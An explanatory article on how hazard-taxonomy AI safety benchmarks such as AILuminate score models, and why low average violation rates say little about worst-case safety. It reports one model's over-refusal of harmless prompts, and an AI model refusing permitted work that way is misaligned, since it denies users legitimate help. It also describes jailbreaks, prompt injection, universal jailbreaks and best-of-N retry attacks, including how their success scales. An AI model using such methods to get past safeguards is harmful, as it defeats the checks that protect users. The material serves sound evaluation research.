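# What average-case AI safety benchmarks can and cannot show about worst-case safety

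## What is a safety benchmark built from a hazard taxonomy, and what does its score measure?

A safety benchmark for a language model consists of test prompts, rules for telling acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, and a method for scoring the results. Many such benchmarks start from a hazard taxonomy, which lists and defines categories of harm such as violent crime, self-harm and breaches of privacy. Writers compose prompts for every category, a program sends them to the model, and a judge, sometimes a person but often another model, decides whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules. An answer that breaks them is called a violating response, and the violation rate is the share of prompts that produce one.

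This format is common. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks their designers defined in advance, and that 79% use a simple pass-or-fail proportion as their main or only result.

One of the most developed examples is AILuminate v1.0, which MLCommons launched in December 2024. MLCommons is a nonprofit association that grew out of a community for benchmarking computing speed. In insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), its president compared AI models with cars and planes, which also need industry-standard testing. Related tests have since followed, and MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports 59,624 test prompts and 109 models by May 2026.

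### How a chat model comes to refuse

The first and largest stage of training teaches a language model to continue text, including dangerous text. Developers then train the model to answer questions helpfully and to decline some of them. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of requests related to national security, lists the usual methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely; a variant replaces the people with a model. A newer method, deliberative alignment, trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Developers also add filters to screen requests and answers, and they monitor accounts for patterns of misuse.

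A safeguard is any training, instruction or filter meant to prevent violating responses or hijacked actions. Refusal training mostly restricts access to a model's knowledge without removing it, which is why so much work goes into finding ways around the training.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards should prevent. A user may set up a role-play, encode the request, or claim that other instructions override the model's own. Patient people find some jailbreaks, and programs find others by searching with random variation or reinforcement learning.

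In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, the user here is the victim. The danger is greater when the model can take actions such as sending messages or making purchases. The term is used loosely, and MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* uses it for jailbreaks as defined above. AILuminate v1.0 tests a single typed prompt and a single reply, with no outside documents or tools, so its score is no evidence of how well a model resists prompt injection.

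*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) separates hazards, which are harmful outcomes, from attacks, which are the methods people use to bring them about. The two vary independently, because people can use the same attack for different hazards or different attacks for the same hazard. Even a detailed hazard taxonomy therefore specifies only the kinds of harm, and whoever writes the prompts decides separately how to ask.

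### Three earlier benchmarks

The early prompt collections came largely out of research on attacks. AdvBench (2023) accompanied work by Andy Zou and colleagues on strings of text that a program optimises until models comply. Maple and colleagues cite that work for showing that such strings carry over from one model to another. Early tests searched answers for stock phrases such as an apology, but Knight and colleagues point out that this method fails when a model apologises in its first paragraph and complies in its second. HarmBench (2024) drew on AdvBench among other sources and added specialised classifiers as judges. It gave researchers a common framework for comparing methods of automated red-teaming, in which programs rather than people deliberately try to make a system fail, and for testing how well refusals held up against them. AIR-Bench 2024 began with a taxonomy compiled from government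 regulations and companies' own policies, which has 45 risk categories, with 314 at the finest level.

A benchmark can later be used for something other than its original purpose. HarmBench is now also part of HELM Safety, a suite that reports a mean score for each model. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on that suite, which makes them hard to tell apart.

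### AILuminate v1.0: from hazard list to judged answer

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve hazard categories. Five concern physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive). Five are nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, count as contextual because they are harmful in some products and wanted in others.

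For most of the crimes, and for weapons and self-harm, the rules allow a model to describe the subject but not to "enable, encourage, or endorse" it. For example, a model may explain in general terms what nerve gas does but may not help make it. Other categories have their own rules. An answer counts as defamation only if it is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. Specialised advice on medical, legal, financial or electoral matters violates the standard if it lacks a disclaimer. The raters do not check whether the advice is right, so bad medical advice can pass if it carries a warning, and a correct statement of where to vote can count as a violation without one.

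Raters follow further guidance on borderline cases. They assess the response and use the prompt only for context. They accept general information that a search engine would supply, unless the user has shown malicious intent. They also allow a character in a story to say things that the model may not say in its own voice. The benchmark therefore defines hazardous content by a set of rules, and Ghosh and colleagues state that they did not develop the taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm.

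MLCommons then bought prompts from three suppliers, in roughly equal numbers and spread evenly over the hazards. The suppliers had to write new material, though they could produce some prompts as variants of a new seed prompt. Fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism. MLCommons randomly drew an official set and a practice set from the resulting pool, each with 12,000 prompts, or 1,000 per hazard category. The official set stays hidden, and published grades use only that set. According to the paper, MLCommons put 10% of the practice set on the open web and supplies the rest on request, but MLCommons describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public in its overview of the benchmark.

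Two simulated users supply the second dimension. The "naive" user is malicious or vulnerable and makes the hazardous request directly. The "knowledgeable" user has the same aims but also a basic grasp of how safeguards work, and so puts the request in a misleading context, such as a claim to a legitimate professional purpose. Neither represents an expert who revises the attack after each reply. Ghosh and colleagues expect such an expert to get unsafe answers at a substantially higher rate.

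The judge is an ensemble of language models. Some are safety classifiers that MLCommons trained further on answers from several systems, labeled by majority vote of three human raters. MLCommons keeps the ensemble's makeup confidential because a developer who knew it could install the judge as a filter and get a perfect score for a system that isn't perfectly safe. MLCommons also tuned the ensemble to miss as few violations as possible, which leads to more false alarms.

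### From judged answers to a grade

The score is a percentage. With N answers in total,

S = (number of unsafe answers / N) × 100%.

A model that gives violating responses to 240 of the 12,000 official prompts scores 2%, and lower is better. AILuminate divides this score, S, by a reference system's score to get a ratio, S* = S / S(reference). To set the reference score, MLCommons finds the two best-scoring "accessible" models (those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights) and uses the worse of their two scores. It does this overall and again for each hazard.

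Four of the five grades depend on the ratio of a system's violation rate to that of a reference system, and one depends on the score itself. MLCommons' draft jailbreak benchmark uses AILuminate's grading logic and sets its grade boundaries at violation rates of 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%. These boundaries imply that the reference system has a violation rate of about 15.4%.

| Grade | Rule in AILuminate v1.0 | Violation rate on the draft jailbreak benchmark's scale |
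|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S of 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less | up to 7.7% |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to just under 3 | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more | 46.3% or more |

On that scale, a system could violate the rules on one prompt in five and still be graded "Good". These percentages do not carry over to AILuminate v1.0, because the draft benchmark uses its own selection of prompts, but in both, "Good" means about as safe as the better small open models of the day. If those models improve, a system can drop a grade even though its behaviour has not changed.

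"Excellent" is the exception, with a threshold of 0.1%, or 12 violating responses in 12,000. A score of exactly 0.1% earns the grade according to the paper's table but not its running text. The threshold also requires a judge that very rarely flags harmless answers, because one that wrongly flagged more than one in a thousand would deny the grade to a flawless system.

No system has reached the top grade on v1.0. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists fifteen systems from 2024, which newer models have since replaced. Four received "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor". The two "Fair" systems were Mistral models without an output filter, and both rose to "Good" when MLCommons tested them with one. A grade therefore applies to a whole system in a given configuration, and a company that uses the same model without the filter cannot rely on the filtered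 system's grade.

### The quantity that the score estimates

Chat systems choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one occasion and a violating response on another. Let V(x) be the probability that the model gives a violating response to prompt x. Let D be the benchmark distribution, the population of prompts from which the benchmark's own prompts come. The score S, as a fraction, is an estimate of

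E[V(x)], with x drawn from D,

which is the mean of V over D. Average-case safety is this expected violation rate on prompts drawn from a stated distribution. The distribution is part of the definition, and the same model has a different average-case safety for every D.

The score can be quite a precise estimate of that mean. If the prompts were independent draws and the judge made no mistakes, a measured rate of 2% on 12,000 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points, and the true mean would probably lie between 1.7% and 2.3%. For a single hazard with 1,000 prompts and the same measured rate, the standard error would be about 0.44 points and the range 1.1% to 2.9%. The real uncertainty is larger, because variants of one seed resemble each other and so provide less information than independent prompts, and because the judge makes mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues name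 the judge's errors as the greatest source of error they had observed, ahead of the choice of prompts and the randomness of the answers. More prompts would reduce the sampling error but would not correct the bias from a judge that errs in one direction.

D is an artificial population, consisting of the prompts that three contractors would write to order for twelve categories and two personas, with every category weighted equally. Real users don't send messages in those proportions, and most of what they send is harmless, so a 2% violation rate on AILuminate does not mean that 2% of a product's conversations go wrong. For this reason, Yu and colleagues recommend calling such figures an "empirical rate" or "observed frequency" rather than a "probability". They also calculate that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied risk after accounting for how often each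 kind of request occurs in real use.

The mean also gives every violation equal weight. An investment tip without a disclaimer adds as much to S as usable help with a weapon. Grading each hazard category separately distinguishes these two cases, but minor and serious violations within a category still count the same. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity.

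The score also doesn't measure how much usefulness a system gives up to be safe. A system that refused every request would have a violation rate of zero. To account for this, Knight and colleagues pair each of their 500 adversarial prompts with a harmless one on a similar topic. Among the models they tested in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, about 14 out of 100, and also the highest refusal rate on the harmless prompts, 21.8%. DeepSeek-R1 refused almost none of the harmless prompts and had a risk score of 78. AILuminate v1.0 has no comparable check for over-refusal, so a low S could reflect either good judgment or indiscriminate refusal.

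### Worst-case safety and the adaptive attacker

Worst-case safety is how the model does on the most damaging input that an attacker with stated means could find. If A is the set of inputs within that attacker's reach, the simplest version of the quantity is

max V(x), over all x in A.

If some violations do more damage than others, V(x) needs to weight them by damage. The average case and the worst case use the same model and the same V, but differ in how x is chosen. In the average case x is drawn at random without regard to the model, whereas in the worst case someone picks x because V is high there.

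This definition includes "stated means" because an attacker with unlimited time and full access to a model's internals can reach far more inputs than someone with a free account and an afternoon. The attacker budget is the number of attempts, or the amount of money, time or computing power, that an attacker may use. A finding about worst-case safety is incomplete without a stated budget, just as a violation rate is incomplete without a stated distribution D.

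An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the safeguard's design or the model's replies. Each new input depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the inputs don't come from a fixed distribution, and the same person will send different sequences to different models. A static attack is one that its author writes in advance and reuses unchanged against every model.

Adding static attacks to a benchmark makes the prompts harder, but the result is still an average. If T is a fixed way of rewriting a prompt, the test measures the mean of V(T(x)) instead of the mean of V(x). In the newest AILuminate benchmark, Maple and colleagues sent 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards, to eight open-weight systems, both as written and rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. They report results for eleven techniques. The average violation rate rose from 11.08% for the original prompts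 to 18.65% for the rewritten ones. The simulated adversary submits one prompt and cannot try again after seeing the response, so the higher rate still describes average-case safety, but on a harder distribution of prompts.

Studies of attackers usually report an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful goals on which at least one attempt succeeds. If an attacker makes a hundred attempts at each of ten goals and succeeds exactly once on each, the success rate is 1% by attempts and 100% by goals. The figure therefore means little unless the study also states which rate it used and how many attempts it allowed. Some studies look instead for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain, and they set different thresholds for "most".

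## Why can a low average failure rate hide a severe worst case?

A low violation rate is evidence that few prompts from the benchmark distribution D draw a violating response. It is easy to read the same figure as evidence that an attacker will struggle to find a prompt that draws one. In terms of V(x) and the attacker's set of inputs A, these are different claims:

Average-case claim: E[V(x)] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D.

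Worst-case claim: V(x) ≤ ε for every x in A.

The average-case claim limits the model's total failures but not how they are distributed across prompts. A model with an average failure rate of 0.1% could fail every time on one prompt in a thousand and never on the rest. The average also places no limit on V(x) for inputs outside D.

The two claims also need different evidence. A large enough random sample from D can support the average-case claim to any desired precision. A single input in A with V(x) above ε refutes the worst-case claim, but passing tests can't prove it unless they cover all of A. For language models, A is usually vast. Rando, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers almost always leave the space of attacks unbounded, since any input could in principle produce a violation.

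One safe response to a prompt does not show that the model will always answer that prompt safely. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with the majority verdict over 20 runs of the same prompt, and found that they agreed 92.5% of the time. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out that the probability of a harmful answer to a fixed prompt is rarely exactly zero. In their example, sampling produced no harmful answers at one setting of the model's randomness and four at a higher setting. The worst-case claim therefore needs a threshold ε above zero, because with ε = 0 it would be false of almost any model.

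Nazeri and colleagues also show how a search can find harmful answers that sampling misses. A language model assigns a probability to each successive fragment of text, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Their program steers the model towards harmful answers, then adds up the probabilities that the unsteered model gives to the answers this produces. This sum is a lower bound on V(x), even when V(x) is so small that ordinary sampling would return only refusals.

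### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a model answers n independent prompts from D without a single violating response, and the judge makes no mistakes. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

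Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits its formal statement to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). Drug regulators use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that it applies equally to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex.

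A hazard category is one such subgroup. If a system has no failures on all 12,000 of AILuminate's official prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.025%, well below the 0.1% required for the top grade. For one hazard's 1,000 prompts, the limit is 0.3%. A system with no failures in the weapons category would receive "Excellent" for that hazard, but the result would not establish that its failure rate is 0.1% or lower. A system with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would have a 37% chance of no failures in 1,000 prompts. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts per hazard with no failures.

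The limits loosen further if a tester wants to rely on them for all twelve hazards at once. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, and the chances add up. To be 95% confident that all twelve are correct, the tester has to accept a limit of about 0.55% for each hazard. Ghosh and colleagues include having too few prompts to identify rare critical events in their list of ways a benchmark can fail.

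Test runs with no failures are also little help in comparing models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 sampled outputs per model typically contain no failure. By the rule of three, this puts the failure rates of both the original model and its fine-tuned version below 0.15%, but it does not show whether fine-tuning made failures rarer. The paper's method makes failures common by reversing the effect of fine-tuning on the model's output scores, then uses those failures to estimate the rate without this change.

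Kaur warns against dismissing a clean run as worthless, and measures its value by how far it shifts the odds between two possible violation rates. On AdvBench's 520 prompts, a clean run multiplies the odds that a model's violation rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by about 14, which is strong evidence. For 0.05% versus 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3. For 0.005% versus 0.01%, it is 1.03, whereas one observed failure would nearly double the odds of the higher rate. Benchmarks of this size are therefore useful for assessing common failures but provide almost no evidence about rare ones, which are the failures that matter for the most serious hazards.

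### Near-duplicate prompts

The 3/n formula assumes independent prompts, but any variants that AILuminate's suppliers wrote from the same seed are not independent. Ghosh and colleagues use the term "bulking" for the general practice of enlarging a benchmark by making small changes to the same prompts or combining them with a list of tactics. One remedy they list is to report the number of original seeds and templates.

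Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with the design effect. If each cluster has m prompts and r is the correlation between results within a cluster,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r,

effective sample size = n / design effect.

If a model passes all 1,000 prompts for one hazard, and those prompts are ten variants each of 100 seeds (an invented example), the strength of the evidence depends on r, the correlation between results on variants of the same seed. The variants are as informative as unrelated prompts when r is 0, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that each cluster of variants counts as a single observation when r is 1, which would reduce the 1,000 passes to 100 observations.

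| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective number of prompts | Approximate 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 | 0.57% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 182 | 1.65% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 3% |

Even a weak correlation nearly doubles the limit. These figures are approximations, because the design effect corrects the variance of an estimate and does not strictly apply to the chance of a clean run. Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly, but finds with both methods that clustering makes a clean run more likely at any given violation rate, so a clean run is weaker evidence that the rate is low.

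Large corrections occur in practice. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing model evaluations, cites earlier work in which the correct standard errors were more than three times the usual ones. The design effect is the square of that ratio. With a ratio of three, it would be nine, and 12,000 prompts would carry as much information as about 1,300 independent ones.

Several answers to one prompt also form a cluster. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, sampled five answers to each, and reported a harmful result for four of the prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual answers, but nobody can calculate the rate per answer from the published figures. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled answers were bad.

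### When the attacker chooses the inputs

The medical methods paper *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no adverse effects to ask how many patients it included and how thoroughly the investigators looked. The rule of three and the design effect address only the first question. For a benchmark, the thoroughness of the search depends on D.

Suppose the inputs come from an attacker's distribution Q instead. The expected violation rate is then

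E_Q[V(x)] = Σ Q(x) V(x) = Σ D(x) · [Q(x)/D(x)] · V(x).

This is still an average over D, but with each V(x) weighted by Q(x)/D(x), the number of times more often the attacker uses x than the benchmark does. If that ratio never exceeds some number W, then

E_Q[V(x)] ≤ W × E_D[V(x)].

If a model commits no violations on 12,000 independent prompts, the upper limit on its violation rate under D is 0.025%. An attacker who makes no input more than 10 times as likely as it is under D can raise that rate to at most 0.25%. At a factor of 1,000 the limit is 25%, and at 4,000 it reaches 100%, so the test no longer rules out any violation rate.

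Factors of that size are easy to reach. If a phrasing appears in one of every 10,000 prompts in D and always gets a violating response, and the model never fails otherwise, the average violation rate is 0.01%. A benchmark of 12,000 independent prompts would have about a 30% chance of missing the phrasing and giving the model a perfect score. An attacker who used the phrasing in half of all requests would succeed on half of them. Using it in every request would raise the success rate to 100% and make Q(x)/D(x) equal to 10,000 for every prompt with the phrasing.

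Where D assigns zero probability, the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. AILuminate v1.0 consists of single prompts, so its D contains no multi-turn conversations. Even if MLCommons used a thousand times as many single prompts, the score would provide no information about such conversations. Kaur proves more generally that, without an assumption linking the two distributions, a clean result on one places no upper limit on the risk under the other.

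It is hard to check whether a link exists in practice. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the benchmarks resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This shows a gap between those benchmarks and ordinary use. As Kaur acknowledges, it is little evidence about attackers, because an adversarial benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary use and still be close to real attacks. Testing that would take a large public collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of none. Even with such a collection, an attacker's Q would not stay fixed, because attackers move towards whatever works on the model they are attacking. In the extreme case, Q puts all its weight on the single most damaging input in A, and E_Q[V(x)] becomes max V(x), the worst case.

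### Twelve failures in 12,000

Twelve violating responses to the 12,000 official prompts are the most that the top grade allows, and several very different models could produce them.

| Source of the twelve failures | Score | Highest V(x) | What an attacker gains by knowing the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 0.1% chance of failure | 0.1% | 0.1% | Nothing, since all prompts are equally good |
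| Twelve unrelated prompts always fail | 0.1% | 100% | Answers to those twelve requests |
| Twelve prompts share a phrasing that always works | 0.1% | 100% | An answer to any request in that phrasing |

The average is the same in every row. The maximum of V(x) distinguishes the model whose chances of failure are evenly spread from the other two, but it doesn't distinguish twelve isolated weaknesses from one that carries over to new requests. If the shared phrasing works across a whole domain, it is a universal jailbreak, and the model that has it is by far the most dangerous of the three. Its score is also the least stable, because if all twelve prompts came from one supplier's seed, a different random draw could have left out that seed and given the model a perfect score.

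A tester can tell these models apart with two quick steps that a single-pass score doesn't include. The first is to send the same twelve prompts again, which would almost certainly produce no failures from the model whose chance of failure is spread across many prompts, and twelve more from either of the others. The second is to write new requests in the shared phrasing, which would show whether the weakness extends to them.

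Failures clustered on particular prompts in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), which collected three answers to each prompt. Three models had average failure rates of roughly 7% to 11%, and another had about 32%. No failures appeared for 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs, while a small group of pairs accounted for most of the failures, and several prompts produced failures all three times. If each model's failures had been spread evenly over the prompts, only about two thirds of the pairs would have had no failures. However, these models failed far more often than one time in a thousand, and the same pattern may not hold for the few remaining failures of a very safe system.

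### Limiting the attacker's means

One objection is that the worst case is too strict a standard to be useful. Nearly every model has some input with V(x) close to 1, so the worst case over all possible inputs barely distinguishes one model from another. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, make a similar point about earlier research on image classifiers. An attacker with no constraints could replace the picture with a different one, so they consider such attackers better suited to checking a test than to representing a realistic threat. Rando and colleagues give a comparable example for language models, in which a user asks a model to repeat harmful text the user has just supplied. The answer may break the rules, but the user learns nothing new. Finding the exact maximum is also computationally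 intractable in most practical settings.

The objection is valid for the maximum over all inputs, but it doesn't justify using the average over D instead. The definition of worst-case safety already limits the attacker to stated means, and Schwinn and colleagues list three things to specify: what the attacker knows about the system, which inputs are allowed, and how much computing effort the attack may take. Researchers studying image classifiers set such a limit by letting an attacker change each pixel only slightly. Rando and colleagues say that resisting these changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and that the limit made defences comparable. They want similarly well-defined problems for language models, although they concede that the image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade.

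One such limit is that attackers can use no input more than W times as often as the benchmark does. The most successful attacker within this limit has a violation rate equal to the average of V(x) over the worst 1/W of D, which is the ordinary average when W = 1. For the model with the shared phrasing, which makes up 0.1% of D, the rate rises from 0.1% at W = 1 to 10% at W = 100 and 100% at W = 1,000. For the model with evenly scattered chances, it stays at 0.1% throughout. This measure falls between the average and the absolute worst case and distinguishes two models that have the same score, but it covers only inputs that D contains.

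To go beyond D, a tester has to specify which inputs belong to A. If A is finite and small, the worst-case claim can be proved statistically, but this can take many answers. For example, MLCommons' draft jailbreak benchmark rewrites each of 264 seed prompts in eleven ways, giving 2,904 inputs. Showing with 95% confidence that V(x) is at most 1% for every input would take about 1,100 clean answers to each, or about 3.2 million in total. Refuting the claim could take a few dozen answers to one bad input.

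For realistic attackers, A is far too large to test exhaustively, so testers have to search it. Schwinn and colleagues explain that a successful attack gives a lower limit on the worst case, while only a mathematical certificate gives an upper limit. They add that certificates are very hard to obtain because language models are large and natural language is complex. An unsuccessful search shows only that one team did not find a damaging input with the means it had. Another team with more time or more attempts may still find one.

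Rando and colleagues also report a view that accepts this and holds that complex defence systems might provide enough security by making successful attacks improbable. That could be right if each attempt requires substantial resources or exposes the attacker to detection. However, this view relies on the violation rate under Q for a stated attacker, and a low violation rate under D does not estimate it.

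## What happens when an attacker can try many times?

A user who gets a refusal can ask again. Because answers vary between attempts, a request that fails once may succeed later, and a program can send it thousands of times with small random changes to the wording. The attacker considered here only retries and does not learn from the replies.

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a harmful request succeeds. If the attacker resends the same prompt x, p is V(x). If the attacker varies the prompt at random, p is the average of V over the variations. When attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

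1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 1%, this comes to about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100, and more than 99.9% for 1,000.

### Requests that differ in difficulty

A benchmark score estimates the mean of p over many requests, and p can vary widely between them. For a given mean, this variation reduces the share of requests on which the attacker eventually succeeds, because further attempts add little when p is high and rarely help when p is close to zero. With a mean of 1% and 100 attempts per request, the attacker could succeed on anywhere from 1% of requests, if one in a hundred always works and the others never do, to 63%, if p is 1% for every request.

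Repeated attempts change the comparison between models that each fail on 12 of 12,000 prompts. The model with a 0.1% chance of failure on every prompt looked safest, but an attacker with 1,000 attempts per prompt would succeed on about 63% of the prompts. The same attacker would still succeed on only twelve prompts against the model with twelve isolated weaknesses.

Statisticians often describe a varying probability with the Beta distribution, in which the density of p is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1) and the mean is a/(a + b). When a is well below 1, most requests have a p close to zero and a few have a much higher one. The total area under that curve is the beta function B(a, b). Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only changes b to b + N, which gives the expected share of requests that stay unbroken, meaning that every attempt on them fails:

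E[(1 − p)^N] = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b).

The expected success after N attempts is therefore

1 − B(a, b + N) / B(a, b).

When the number of attempts, N, is large, the share of requests that remain unbroken falls roughly as N^(−a). Ten times as many attempts would leave 79% of the previously unbroken requests intact if a = 0.1, but only 10% if a = 1.

The table compares three invented models with a mean of 1%.

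| Attempts per request | Every request has p = 1% | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 37% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 50% |

Under Beta(0.1, 9.9), about half the requests have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt, and fewer than one in five have a chance above the 1% average. A benchmark that makes one attempt per request would give all three models the same expected score.

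Which of two models looks safer can also change with N. A model with Beta(0.1, 4.9) has a mean of 2%, twice that of a model with Beta(1, 99). After ten attempts per request, the attacker succeeds on 11% of requests to the first model and 9% of requests to the second. After 100 attempts, the rates are 27% for the first and 50% for the second.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

Researchers call this attack best-of-N, because the attacker makes N attempts and needs only one success. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested it on models that newer ones have since replaced, using 159 requests from HarmBench with small random changes to the text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the unaltered requests when asked once. With altered requests, the attack succeeded on 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000.

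Those last two figures show how much p differed between requests. If p had been the same for every request, an attack that failed on 59% of them after 100 attempts would have failed on practically none after 10,000. It still failed on 22%, which corresponds to an a of about 0.2. The random changes to the requests also raised the success rate. With 500 attempts, it was 3.5 times as high as with plain resending on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 22 times as high on GPT-4o.

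Hughes and colleagues found that −log(ASR) fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts, N, where ASR (attack success rate) is the share of requests for which at least one of the N attempts succeeded. Using the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the ASR after 10,000 text attempts, or 7,200 with images or audio, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models on which the attack eventually succeeded most often.

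The Beta model may explain this pattern. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* to predict the results of 1,000 attempts per request from only 100. They tested GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B on 159 HarmBench requests, using three kinds of attack and two automatic judges, which gave twelve combinations of model, attack and judge. The attacks were random changes to the text, additions written by a trained model, and rewriting by a model trained with reinforcement learning.

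Their baseline puts each request's success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance of at least one success in N attempts, and averages the results. Its weakness is that a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets p = 0, so its forecast chance of success stays at zero however large N is. By the rule of three, 100 failures are compatible with a p of up to 3%, at which at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

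Feng and colleagues instead estimate a and b from the number of successes on every request. If n is the number of attempts already made, their main formula is

predicted ASR at N = 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^a.

For example, if 100 attempts succeeded on 60% of requests and a = 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts would be 84%. Across the twelve combinations, the average error fell from 12.04 percentage points for the baseline to 1.66, a cut of 86.2%. (The paper's introduction gives 89.6%, which disagrees with its abstract and results table.) With random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini and one of the judges, the baseline forecast 77.2% and the Beta method forecast 89.4%, while the measured rate was 92.6%.

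The same formula gives the number of attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. From 200 attempts per request against Llama-3.1-8B, the method predicted that random text changes would need about 466 attempts to succeed on 95% of requests, and the measured number was 484. For the attack trained with reinforcement learning, it predicted 382 and the measured number was 320. The formula implies that risk grows slowly when a is small, although the paper comments that it grows quickly. Cutting the share of requests that remain unbroken to a tenth takes 10^(1/a) times as many attempts, which is 100 times for a = 0.5 and ten billion times for a = 0.1.

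Feng and colleagues conclude that models that look robust on a single attempt (N = 1) can deteriorate rapidly under repeated attempts. The change in ranking they demonstrate is between attacks on the same model, not between models. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes were less successful than the trained model's additions on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. This supports measuring how attack success changes with the number of attempts.

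### Rare failures in ordinary use

A model can also have many chances to fail without a persistent attacker. If each answer has a one in a million chance of being dangerous, a million independent answers have a 63% chance of including at least one dangerous answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast such failures from a much smaller test, even one in which none occurred.

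They estimate V(x) for every test query and use only the ten highest values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a regular pattern among these. Writing p for V(x), they convert each value into a score,

s = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. Near the top of the range, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above s is roughly a straight line in s. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a larger number of queries.

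Each tenfold increase in queries therefore multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has p of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has p of one in 10,000. The factor is then two thirds, and the forecast p for the worst query is about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000. A test that sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing.

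Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for four models from 2024 or earlier. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the average and spread of all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, because some misses were large.

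To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, though a model could word the same information in many other ways. A smaller experiment sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Its predictions of when the highest p would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

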